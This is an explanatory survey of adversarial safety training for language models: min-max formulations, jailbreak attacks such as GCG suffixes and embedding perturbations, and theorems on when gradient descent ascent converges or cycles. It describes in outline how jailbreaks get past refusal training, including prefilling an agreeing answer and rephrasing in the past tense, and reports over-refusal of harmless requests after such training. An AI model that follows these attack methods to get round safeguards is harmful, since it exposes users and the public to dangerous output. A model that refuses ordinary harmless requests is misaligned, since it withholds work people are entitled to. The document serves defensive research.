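# Convergence and cycling in min-max safety training of language models

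## Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and the shortcuts used to solve it

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attack searches for inputs on which the current model fails, and the next training update teaches the model to handle them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for the eye to notice. Since about 2023 they have also applied it to the safety training of language models. Here the attack looks for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded or extended to get past the model's safeguards. The model fails when it complies, and training teaches it to refuse.

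Adversarial training is a min-max problem because the attack raises a loss that the training lowers. Fully solving the attacker's maximisation before every update takes too much compute, so practical methods use partial attacks. Optimisation theory and experiments on image and language models all bear on whether training on partial attacks still solves the original problem.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that most later work took over. Formulations of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of the 1930s and 1940s. With Φ for the worst-case loss, it reads:

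$$\min_{\theta} \Phi(\theta), \qquad \Phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, θ stands for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for its correct label, such as "frog", and L for the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on that label. The perturbation δ is a change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change to a photograph, the expectation E averages this loss over photographs, and the minimum is the lowest such average over all choices of weights.

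*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the same structure for refusal. Here x is a harmful request, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The allowed set contains every prompt an adversary can make from x by adding a suffix or rephrasing, while keeping the harmful intent. The loss is the probability that the model's answer complies with the request.

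The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the worst δ for fixed weights, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by updating θ. Once the best attack is in place, Φ depends only on the weights. The formulation is appealing because if Φ is close to zero, no allowed attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But even the best weights may leave Φ high. When Mądry and colleagues used a strong attack to train networks that were too small, the resulting classifiers put every image in the same class.

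### What counts as a solution

A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of weights and attack where neither the defender nor the attacker can do better by changing only their own part. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this is the wrong target for adversarial training. It comes from games in which both players move at once, but in adversarial training the defender commits to weights first and the attacker responds. The order makes no difference when the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the attack, but a neural network's loss generally has neither property.

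A saddle point may not exist. Jin and colleagues give the example of a single weight θ, an attack consisting of a single number δ, and the loss sin(θ + δ). The defender can shift θ to bring the loss to −1 against any fixed attack, and the attacker can shift δ to bring it to +1 against any fixed weight, so no pair (θ, δ) is optimal for both. The worst-case loss Φ(θ) is 1 for every θ, so training could cycle forever without changing it.

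The solution that fits the sequential game is a global minimax point, which pairs weights that minimise Φ with a best attack against them. One always exists if the loss is continuous and both sets of choices are closed and bounded, but finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is efficient on every instance. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local minimax point, where the attack is the best among nearby attacks and the weights are the best among nearby weights when the attacker can respond with a small change. In their example −θ² + 5θδ − δ², the point (0, 0) is local minimax without being a saddle point. The defender would gain by moving away if the attack stayed at zero, but the attacker's best reply to a move to θ is δ = 2.5θ, which raises the loss to 5.25θ², so the defender does better to stay.

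Another of their examples shows that the attack can keep changing even when the weights are good. Let the loss be 0.2θδ − cos δ, with δ confined to a range around zero in which the loss has two peaks, near π and −π. The worst-case loss is roughly 1 + 0.63|θ|, so the best weight is θ = 0, where the two attacks produce equal loss. But the loss against either attack alone still slopes in θ there, so a gradient step against the attack just found moves the weight off its best value and makes the other attack the stronger one.

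Convergence theorems usually guarantee something weaker, convergence to a stationary point of Φ, where the gradient of the worst-case loss is zero, because minimising Φ globally is NP-hard even when the inner maximisation is easy. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) calls a point ε-stationary when the length of the gradient of Φ is at most ε. This definition must be modified where Φ has kinks, as in the last example, because the gradient is undefined there. The worst-case loss can also still be high at a stationary point.

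The goal of safety training is to find weights at which Φ is low. Φ can be low even if the attack has not converged, and convergence does not guarantee a low Φ, since the attack may be stuck at a weak local maximum.

### Two attacks on an image

For one CIFAR-10 photograph the inner maximisation has 3,072 unknowns, one for each colour value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a way to set them all at once, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With a budget of 8/255, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, it works like this:

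1. Run the photograph through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each colour value.
3. Keep only the sign of each rate.
4. Add 8/255 where the sign is positive and subtract 8/255 where it is negative.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) sets δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), changing each pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would maximize it exactly, because each pixel would contribute independently. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is also exact for logistic regression. Linearity also explains why tiny changes do so much damage, since their effects add up across thousands of pixels. In a deep network, the loss is nonlinear within the box of allowed changes, so the corner FGSM selects may not maximize the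 loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The version that Mądry and colleagues used to train on CIFAR-10 has a budget of 8 and takes seven steps of size 2. It starts at a random point in the box. Each step computes the gradient at the altered image, moves every colour value by 2 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and projects the result back into the box by cutting off any excess. A value that starts 3 above the original and keeps a positive gradient goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts to 8.

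To test whether PGD finds the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks that gradients miss. Even so, more steps helped the attacker somewhat. Their trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The seven-step attack used in training therefore understated the damage by about four points.

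### How refusal training differs

A pixel's value can be changed slightly, but a token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit, can only be replaced with another token. *MixAT* (2025), which combines attacks on text with attacks on embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model), describes three common allowed sets: the rephrasings of a request, the request followed by any suffix of fixed length, and a ball of small shifts around the request's embeddings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches the suffix set by using gradients to propose token swaps, testing candidates on the model and keeping the best.

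Attacks on language models also have a narrower aim than attacks on image classifiers, where any wrong label will usually do. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that an attack on a language model tries to produce one particular harmful continuation. Their training loss has an "away" term, which makes that continuation less likely under attack, and a "toward" term, which makes a fixed refusal more likely. The attack directly opposes only the away term, so the attacker and the model no longer optimize the same loss in opposite directions, and theorems about a single loss L describe this kind of training only loosely.

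A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the refusal objective but isn't useful. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark for automated attacks and refusals, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore added a third term that trains on ordinary conversations. This does not always prevent over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. In the *MixAT* evaluation, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on GCG suffixes answered only 30% of a set of harmless requests, while the comparison model without adversarial training answered all of them.

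Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge, often another language model, rates as having elicited the harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers could change the ASR by up to 30% under the cruder, string-matching judges of earlier work. The ASR of a single attack can also be well below the worst case. *MixAT* counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds. On an undefended Llama3-8B, the best single attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 90%.

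### The cost, and the shortcuts

In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to produce one GCG test case against a 7-billion-parameter model. Their training run had 500 updates with eight test cases each, so building every test case from scratch would take over 1,300 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself. Adversarial training has had this problem from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM partly as a remedy for the slow optimisation that had made adversarial training impractical.

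Five shortcuts recur, often in combination.

- Taking only a few attack steps saves the gradient computations that a fuller search would spend on the last part of the climb.
- A warm start saves the early part, because the attack resumes from a stored result; the R2D2 method of Mazeika and colleagues gives stored suffixes five more GCG steps at a time.
- A single step, as in FGSM, cuts the attack to one gradient, at the risk of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.
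- Perturbing embeddings or hidden states (the model's internal activations) saves the search over token combinations, since ordinary gradient steps work there.
- A trained attacker model saves the separate search for each prompt: a second language model learns to write attacks, and a new one then costs a single generation.

Training on perturbed embeddings and hidden states can take far less compute than training on GCG suffixes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, counted forward and backward passes through the model. Training on GCG suffixes took 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, while training on perturbed embeddings and hidden states took nine times as many. The gap between the two adversarial methods was much smaller in GPU-hours, at about 36-fold.

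These shortcuts distort the problem in different ways. Few steps, warm starts and single steps search the original set less thoroughly, so they can only underestimate the maximum. The same is true of an attacker model that writes prompts from the allowed set. Perturbing embeddings replaces the set itself. Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no text, as *MixAT* notes, so the loss they produce may be higher or lower than the worst that real prompts can cause. Sometimes the shortcut becomes part of the problem's definition. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets no bound on the size of its embedding perturbations, so only the number of steps limits the attack. There is then no separate, bounded worst case to check the steps against.

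### Three questions about the result

Most of these methods are related to gradient descent ascent (GDA), which takes gradient steps that change the weights to lower the loss and the attack to raise it. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) cites earlier results showing that GDA with equal step sizes can cycle or diverge when the loss is not both convex in the weights and concave in the attack.

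A training curve alone does not show whether adversarial training has settled at a low worst-case loss. The curve measures loss on the attacks found, which within a fixed allowed set is never higher than the loss on the best attacks. A falling curve may therefore mean that the model has become robust or that the attack has become weak. The attack can become weak through gradient masking, where the gradients are a poor guide and the attack fails even though successful attacks exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) ranks gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of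 those completely and one partially. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on it.

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem does not guarantee robustness to attacks outside the allowed set, and for language models this gap is wide. Hu and colleagues contrast an image classifier, which must keep its label under small changes, with a safe language model, which must avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. They distinguish the error caused by a weak inner attack from the error caused by training on too narrow a range of prompts. They attribute the failure to the second when a model resists an elaborate optimised suffix but complies with the same request in the past tense or in another language. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe a different gap, in which adversarial training has taught a model to open with a refusal, but an attacker who can write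 the first few words of its answer, so that it opens with agreement, can often get the rest.

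## Mathematical results: when gradient descent ascent converges and when it cycles

Theorems about gradient descent ascent (GDA) concern losses much simpler than a language model's, but they show which properties of a loss make training converge and which let it cycle. The usual first example is the loss f(x, y) = xy, where x and y are single numbers. Here x stands for the weights, which the defender adjusts to lower the loss, and y for the attack, which the attacker adjusts to raise it. The only saddle point is (0, 0), where neither the defender nor the attacker can change the loss alone.

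### The loss xy

Simultaneous GDA with step size η updates both numbers from the same pair:

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring the new values and adding them cancels the cross terms and gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore takes the pair further from the solution, however small η is. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). It turns by about 5.7 degrees per step and completes a full turn in about 63 steps. After 100 steps, its distance from the solution has grown about 1.64-fold. The distance grows because each update is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the pair moves along a tangent to its current circle and lands outside it.

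Alternating GDA uses the new weight to update the attack, so y′ = y + ηx′, and x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. Substituting y′ into x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ gives y² + x′(x′ + ηy). Since x′ + ηy = x, this equals y² + x′x, or x² + y² − ηxy. The pair therefore circles forever on an ellipse, which for η = 0.1 is about 5% longer than it is wide. Updating the attack before the weight, the usual order in adversarial training, only tilts the ellipse the other way.

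The extragradient method computes where a simultaneous step would lead, takes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original pair. Each step therefore requires two gradient computations. For xy, the update is x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx, so the squared distance from the solution shrinks to 1 − η² + η⁴ times its previous value at each step. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps.

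Plain GDA can do as well if some of its step sizes are negative. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) describes a schedule in which the two sides take turns stepping the wrong way. On xy, the defender first steps by h the right way while the attacker steps by h the wrong way, and then they swap. The rotations cancel over the two steps, and both x and y shrink to 1 − h² times their starting values.

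The differences between the methods also appear in a small image model. In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator only shifted random noise by a vector, and their discriminator had a single layer. From the same starting point near a stationary point, simultaneous GDA spiralled outwards, alternating GDA fell into a stable cycle, and extragradient converged.

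### Averaging the path

For losses that are convex in x and concave in y, averaging the (x, y) pairs removes the circling. After one turn of the simultaneous run above, the pair is 1.37 from the solution, but the average of the run's 63 pairs is about (−0.001, −0.058). Each update changes x by −ηy, so the average of y over T steps equals (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT), which tends to zero if x stays bounded. Under simultaneous updates with a fixed step, x eventually grows faster than T, so the classical theorems use decaying steps. Convex-concave problems then need on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach accuracy ε, according to *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*.

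The average is useful when the loss is convex because, by Jensen's inequality, the loss at an average of several weights is then no higher than the average of their losses. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, point out that this argument fails without convexity. For example, the loss (x² − 1)² is 0 at both x = 1 and x = −1 but 1 at their average, x = 0. Neural networks have the same problem, since reordering a network's hidden units leaves its behaviour unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the reordered ones generally gives a worse network. The theorem therefore does not cover the exponential moving average (EMA) of a language model's weights used in some attacker-defender training, though the EMA may still help in practice.

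### An exact attacker

Now suppose that y must lie in [−1, 1] and that the attacker finds the best y before every weight update. The best attack is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. FGSM with a budget of 1 would also find it, because the loss is linear in y. The worst-case loss is Φ(x) = |x|, and with η = 0.1 the weight moves towards zero by 0.1 per update. Starting from x = 0.95, it reaches 0.05 after nine updates, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 indefinitely, while the attack alternates between −1 and 1.

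An exact attacker thus removes the spiral, but the attack still does not settle. This does little harm to the defender, since Φ stays at 0.05 and smaller steps would bring it lower. Training has therefore worked even though the attacks do not converge, which one can see by logging Φ as well as the attacks.

Subtracting (μ/2)y² from the loss makes the attack converge as well. The new loss, xy − (μ/2)y², is strongly concave in y, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount μ everywhere. The best attack is therefore unique. It equals x/μ as long as that value is inside the allowed range, so it changes smoothly as x passes through zero. Near zero the worst-case loss is x²/(2μ), which doesn't have the kink of |x|, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to x at the best attack (Danskin's theorem).

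Even simultaneous GDA can now converge, because the added term pulls y back towards zero while the pair rotates. For μ below 2, the square of the spiral's size changes by a factor of 1 − μη + η² per step, so the spiral shrinks when η is smaller than μ. With μ = 1 and η = 0.1, it shrinks to about 1% of its size in 100 steps, but with μ = 0.05 and the same η, it grows. Grimmer and colleagues saw the same transition in their GAN when they penalised large parameters on both sides. As they raised the penalty, the GDA path went from diverging to cycling, and the cycle then shrank to a point at a penalty coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6.

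### Guarantees for a faster attacker

Lin, Jin and Jordan extend this to losses that are nonconvex in the weights. Their method, two-time-scale GDA, takes much smaller steps for the weights than for the attack. Each update to the attack starts from its previous value (a warm start). The proof bounds how far the attack lags behind the best attack as the weights slowly change. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth (its gradient changes at a bounded rate) and concave in the attack y, and that the allowed attacks form a convex, bounded set.

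Under these assumptions, the method needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to find an ε-stationary point of Φ, or 1/ε⁸ with noisy gradients from random batches. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 64, or by 256 with noisy gradients. If the loss is strongly concave in y, the bounds improve to κ²/ε² and κ³/ε⁴, where the condition number κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest curvature in y. The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen iterate, not to the last one.

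Where Φ has a kink, the theorem measures stationarity on a smoothed copy of Φ. Near zero, the smoothed copy of |x| is x², so the slope at x = 0.05 is 0.1 instead of 1. By this measure, the hovering weight in the example above is nearly stationary, even though its attack keeps flipping. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* justifies this measure by noting that practitioners want the robust classifier and have little interest in recovering the adversarial noise.

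Even when the loss is not globally concave in the attack, a faster attacker helps GDA converge near a solution. In *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022) credit Fiez and Ratliff (2021) with showing how to construct a finite ratio of attack step to weight step that guarantees local convergence. Li and colleagues then bound the ratio needed at a strict local minimax point, where the loss curves downwards in the attack and Φ curves upwards in the weights. A ratio of at least 2κ is enough for convergence from nearby, and each further digit of accuracy then takes a fixed number of steps. With a ratio of κ or less, there are losses on which GDA fails to converge for every choice of weight step.

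The loss −θ² + 5θδ − δ² shows why the ratio of the two step sizes matters. Its point (0, 0) is local minimax but not a saddle point. The first term pushes the weight θ away from zero, and the last pulls the attack δ back towards zero. With a step of 0.01 on both sides, the push and the pull balance, and because the steps are discrete, θ and δ spiral outwards, with the spiral growing about 11% wider every 100 updates. Doubling the attack's step strengthens the pull but not the push, and the spiral shrinks to about 45% of its size over 100 updates. Taking several small attack steps per weight update has much the same effect as taking one larger attack step.

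In practice, training does not always require the worst-case ratio. Li and colleagues trained GANs on two image datasets with equal steps for both networks and still obtained recognisable images.

### Cycles that contain no solution

Far from a solution, or with a loss that is not concave in the attack, the pair can end up in a cycle that attracts every nearby path. A small change to xy is enough:

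$$f(x,y) = xy + c\left(\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{y^4}{4}\right) - c\left(\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{x^4}{4}\right)$$

When c = 0.1 and the steps are so small that the path is practically continuous, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate c(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴). This rate is positive when the distance is below 1 (except at the origin) and negative when the distance is above √2, so the pair drifts into the ring between these distances. The gradient is zero only at the origin, so the pair can't stop in the ring and ends up circling the origin at a distance of about 1.15.

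Cycling is harmful in this example. Φ has its minimum of 0.025 at x = 0, but in every cycle the weight reaches about 1.15 and −1.15, where Φ is about 2.2. A run stopped at an arbitrary moment could return any weight between these extremes.

*The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that such cycles trap a family of methods that includes GDA, extragradient, their alternating versions, versions that average each new state with the previous one, and versions that take a fixed number of attack steps, such as five, for each weight update. The theorems assume noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink towards zero. As the steps shrink, the look-ahead correction that makes extragradient converge on xy shrinks even faster, and in the long run every method in the family follows the same continuous motion. If that motion has an attracting cycle, methods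 that start near the cycle converge to it with high probability. The paper also constructs losses in which an unstable cycle surrounds a good min-max point, so noise tends to drive the methods away from that point.

Another kind of cycling appears when parameters pass through nonlinear functions before entering a simple zero-sum game, as might happen when each side controls a network and only the outputs enter the loss. Suppose the loss is tanh(a)·tanh(b), where the defender controls a and the attacker controls b. This is the game xy with x = tanh(a) and y = tanh(b), but the loss is neither convex in a nor concave in b. Under continuous GDA, cosh(2a) + cosh(2b) stays constant, so every path that starts away from the origin is a closed loop. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues cite earlier work that proved recurrence, meaning that paths keep returning close to where they started, for a broader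 class of games that are neither convex nor concave.

Some methods do escape these cycles. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, use extragradient steps whose look-ahead does not shrink to zero. They require the weak Minty condition, which limits how far the update may point away from a solution z*. Writing F(z) for the gradient with its attack part reversed, so that GDA moves along −F(z), the condition for a problem without constraints is

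$$\langle F(z),\, z - z^*\rangle \;\ge\; \rho\,\lVert F(z)\rVert^2 \quad\text{for all } z, \qquad \rho > -\frac{1}{2L}$$

where L bounds how fast F changes. For xy the left side is always zero, so the condition holds with ρ = 0. A negative ρ permits updates that point somewhat away from the solution. The smallest squared residual, a measure of how far the method is from stopping, then falls in proportion to one over the number of iterations. Pethick and colleagues also show that a version with fixed steps can fail once ρ is too negative. Their adaptive version, which chooses its look-ahead from the local curvature, converged on an example where Hsieh and colleagues had found an attracting cycle.

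The perturbed xy loss behaves similarly. With c = 0.1 and a fixed step larger than about 0.23, ordinary extragradient spirals towards the origin when it starts nearby. It finds the best weight, x = 0, but pairs it with y = 0, the weakest attack in the neighbourhood. So convergence of the pair is not evidence that the attack is strong.

The method of Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues needs no such condition. For smooth losses on a box, and under mild technical assumptions, it converges to a local min-max equilibrium, where neither side can gain appreciably by making a small move alone. It starts in a corner of the box and works on one variable at a time, moving so that the equilibrium conditions already met continue to hold. In one of their two-variable tests, GDA and extragradient fell into the same cycle from every starting point except the solution, while the new method went almost directly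 to the solution. But the method uses second derivatives, and the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them with respect to the weights alone. The theorem also gives no useful bound on the running time.

*Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs less computation and ties each side to a slowly moving average of its own past values. The method escaped the cycles in four standard test problems, but the paper doesn't prove that it always would. The paper does prove convergence in on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations, assuming either concavity or a condition on one side of the problem. When that condition holds for the attacker, a small gradient implies that the attack is close to the global maximum. This would exclude weak local maxima, including the flat regions that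 cause some gradient masking.

### How hard the general problem is

No method that relies on smoothness alone can efficiently avoid all these difficulties. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) studied the problem of finding a pair of choices, one for each side, where neither side can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a pair always exists if δ is small enough relative to ε. If δ is large enough for each side to reach all its choices, the pair must be a saddle point to within ε. Such a point may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

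In the local version, a solution does exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a fixed-point or similar argument guarantees a solution without giving an efficient way to find it. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They include computing Nash equilibria of general games, and none has a known polynomial-time algorithm. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that an algorithm that uses only values and gradients of the loss may need exponentially many evaluations. Ordinary minimisation needs only on the order of 1/ε evaluations to find a comparable local solution.

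The 2020 theorem did not apply to adversarial training, however, because it assumed coupled constraints, where one side's choice limits the other's. Its hard instances require x and y to stay close together. In safety training, the limit on a suffix's length or an embedding perturbation's size does not depend on the model's weights, so the constraints have product form, meaning each side chooses from its own fixed set.

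Most of the difficulty comes from the coupling between x and y in the constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof of hardness, using a loss that is quadratic in x and linear in y. Because this loss is concave in y, two-time-scale GDA handles it efficiently under product constraints.

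In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the local problem is PPAD-hard even when each variable can take any value in [0, 1] regardless of the others. Earlier hardness proofs for games made one player imitate the other. This does not work when the players' interests are opposed, because one player's attempt to move closer makes the other move away. The new proof builds two hard problems into a single loss. At any solution, the variables either simulate a circuit correctly, which solves the first problem, or make an error that gives a solution to the second.

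Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect the result to cycling. In minimisation, every sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, so the path cannot return to an earlier point. Gradient descent ascent (GDA) generally has no quantity that falls with every step, so the same argument does not rule out cycles.

Three further results appeared within months:

- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that under product constraints any algorithm that sees only values and gradients needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, whatever computation it does in between.
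- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that PPAD-hardness holds even for sums of products of two variables, with each variable in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached a similar result at the same time and left open whether coarser approximations are easier.
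- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found that high accuracy is hard even with one variable on each side. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, and even full knowledge of the formula for the loss probably does not allow a polynomial-time solution.

These worst-case results use specially constructed losses, so they do not show that refusal training runs into the same difficulty. But they rule out a general guarantee of efficient convergence that assumes only a smooth loss and separate constraints, so a proof that refusal training converges efficiently would have to use some further property of language models or of the attacks on them. The theorems also concern pairs that neither side can improve locally, a stronger condition than a defender needs.

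### Refusal training and the assumptions

Whether the attacker's problem meets the conditions of the positive theorems depends on what the attacker controls.

| The attacker chooses | Continuous? | Smooth? | Concave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tokens of a suffix or a rephrasing | No | No | Not defined |
| A perturbation of embeddings or hidden states | Yes | Yes, if the model's activation functions are smooth | Not in general |
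| The weights of an attacker model | Yes | Usually, for the expected loss over the prompts it writes | Not in general |
| The probabilities of prompts on a fixed list | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the loss is linear in them |

Almost none of this theory applies to text attacks. GCG, for example, swaps whole tokens, so it never takes the small ascent steps that the theorems cover.

Attacks on embeddings come closer to meeting these assumptions. They are continuous, and if they have a size limit they usually form a convex, bounded set. Hu and colleagues set no size limit, so their perturbations do not form a bounded set. Concavity is the assumption least likely to hold. It would mean that the midpoint between two equally strong perturbations is always at least as strong as either. But if one perturbation works by making a request look like fiction and another by making it look like a translation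 exercise, their midpoint may not work at all. Strong concavity would also allow only one best attack per request. A penalty on large perturbations could enforce strong concavity, but only if it outweighed the upward curvature of the model's loss, and it would change the attacker's problem to one that favours small perturbations.

The theorems also assume that both sides share one loss. The training method of Xhonneux and colleagues does not meet this assumption because it has a separate refusal term. That term might reduce or increase the rotation, and results for a single shared loss do not show which.

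Short training runs also show little about long-run behaviour. On xy with a step size of 0.01, one turn takes about 628 updates, so a run of a few hundred updates would end before the first turn was complete. For part of that turn, the weight would move steadily towards its best value, which would look like convergence.

Concavity certainly holds only in the last row of the table. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 jailbreak prompts and the attacker chooses only how often each one appears in training. The expected loss is then linear in those frequencies, and therefore concave. If it is also smooth in the model's weights, two-time-scale GDA is guaranteed to reach a nearly stationary point of the worst-case loss over the list. But the guarantee covers only those 1,000 prompts, and adding newly found attacks to the list changes the optimization problem.

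## Mathematical results: what an approximate attack does to the defender's gradient

The defender wants to lower the worst-case loss Φ, but each update uses the gradient of the loss at a single attack. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which that gradient is also the gradient of Φ. Practical attacks rarely meet these conditions in full, and how much this matters depends on how they fall short.

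### Danskin's theorem

Suppose the set S of allowed attacks is closed and bounded, the loss is continuous, and its gradient with respect to the weights varies continuously with both the weights and the attack. Let S*(θ) be the set of best attacks on one training example when the weights are θ. If the weights move in a direction d, Φ for that example changes at the rate

$$D_d\,\Phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \big\langle d,\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big\rangle$$

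When there is only one best attack δ*, ∇Φ(θ) equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. The defender can then treat the attacked input as an ordinary training example, without working out how the attacker would respond to the update.

The attack's response to a change in the defender's weight drops out of the defender's gradient because the loss is flat in the attack at its maximum. For the loss θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the weight and δ is the attack, the best attack is δ = θ and the maximum loss Φ is θ²/2, which is 0.125 at θ = 0.5. If the weight rises to 0.6, the loss is 0.175 if the attack stays at 0.5 and 0.180 if it adjusts to 0.6. The adjustment therefore accounts for only 0.005 of the increase in loss, and its share of the increase shrinks towards zero as the change in the weight gets smaller.

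Danskin's theorem, unlike the convergence theorems for gradient descent ascent, also covers text attacks, because a finite set of prompts is closed and bounded. Its smoothness condition is harder to meet, since common network components such as ReLU, which has a kink at zero, violate it (Cevher, 2023, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*). *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version for losses with kinks, but it still requires at least one true maximiser. A wrong attack can stop training altogether. For the loss θδ with δ between −1 and 1, the best attack at θ = 0.5 is δ = 1, which gives a gradient of 1, but the useless attack δ = 0 gives a gradient of 0.

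*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to ordinary adversarial training, because PGD offers no proof that it has found a maximiser. Mądry and colleagues gave the partial answer that if the attack found is the best one within some smaller region, its gradient is the right one for an attacker confined to that region. A small enough step also lowers the loss on that attack. Neither fact implies that Φ falls, because the step may raise the loss on a different attack.

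### When several attacks tie

Mądry and colleagues also claimed, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any best attack lowers Φ if that gradient is non-zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. In the 2023 lecture, Cevher, a co-author of the paper, gives the counterexample of the loss θδ with δ between −1 and 1, for which Φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a best attack. If the attacker returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so a step of size η moves θ to −η and raises Φ from 0 to η, however small η is.

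The error was to use one best attack where the theorem takes a maximum over all the best attacks. In the counterexample the weight is already at its best value, so no step could lower Φ, but the same error can raise Φ even where another step would lower it. Suppose two jailbreaks, one that presents a request as fiction and one that presents it as a translation exercise, tie for the highest loss. Suppose also that the model has two weights and that the gradients of the two losses are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). A step against the first gradient lowers the loss on the fiction prompt at rate 1 but raises the loss on the translation prompt at rate 0.6, so Φ rises. A step along −(0.2, 0.4), the negative of the average gradient, lowers both losses at the same rate.

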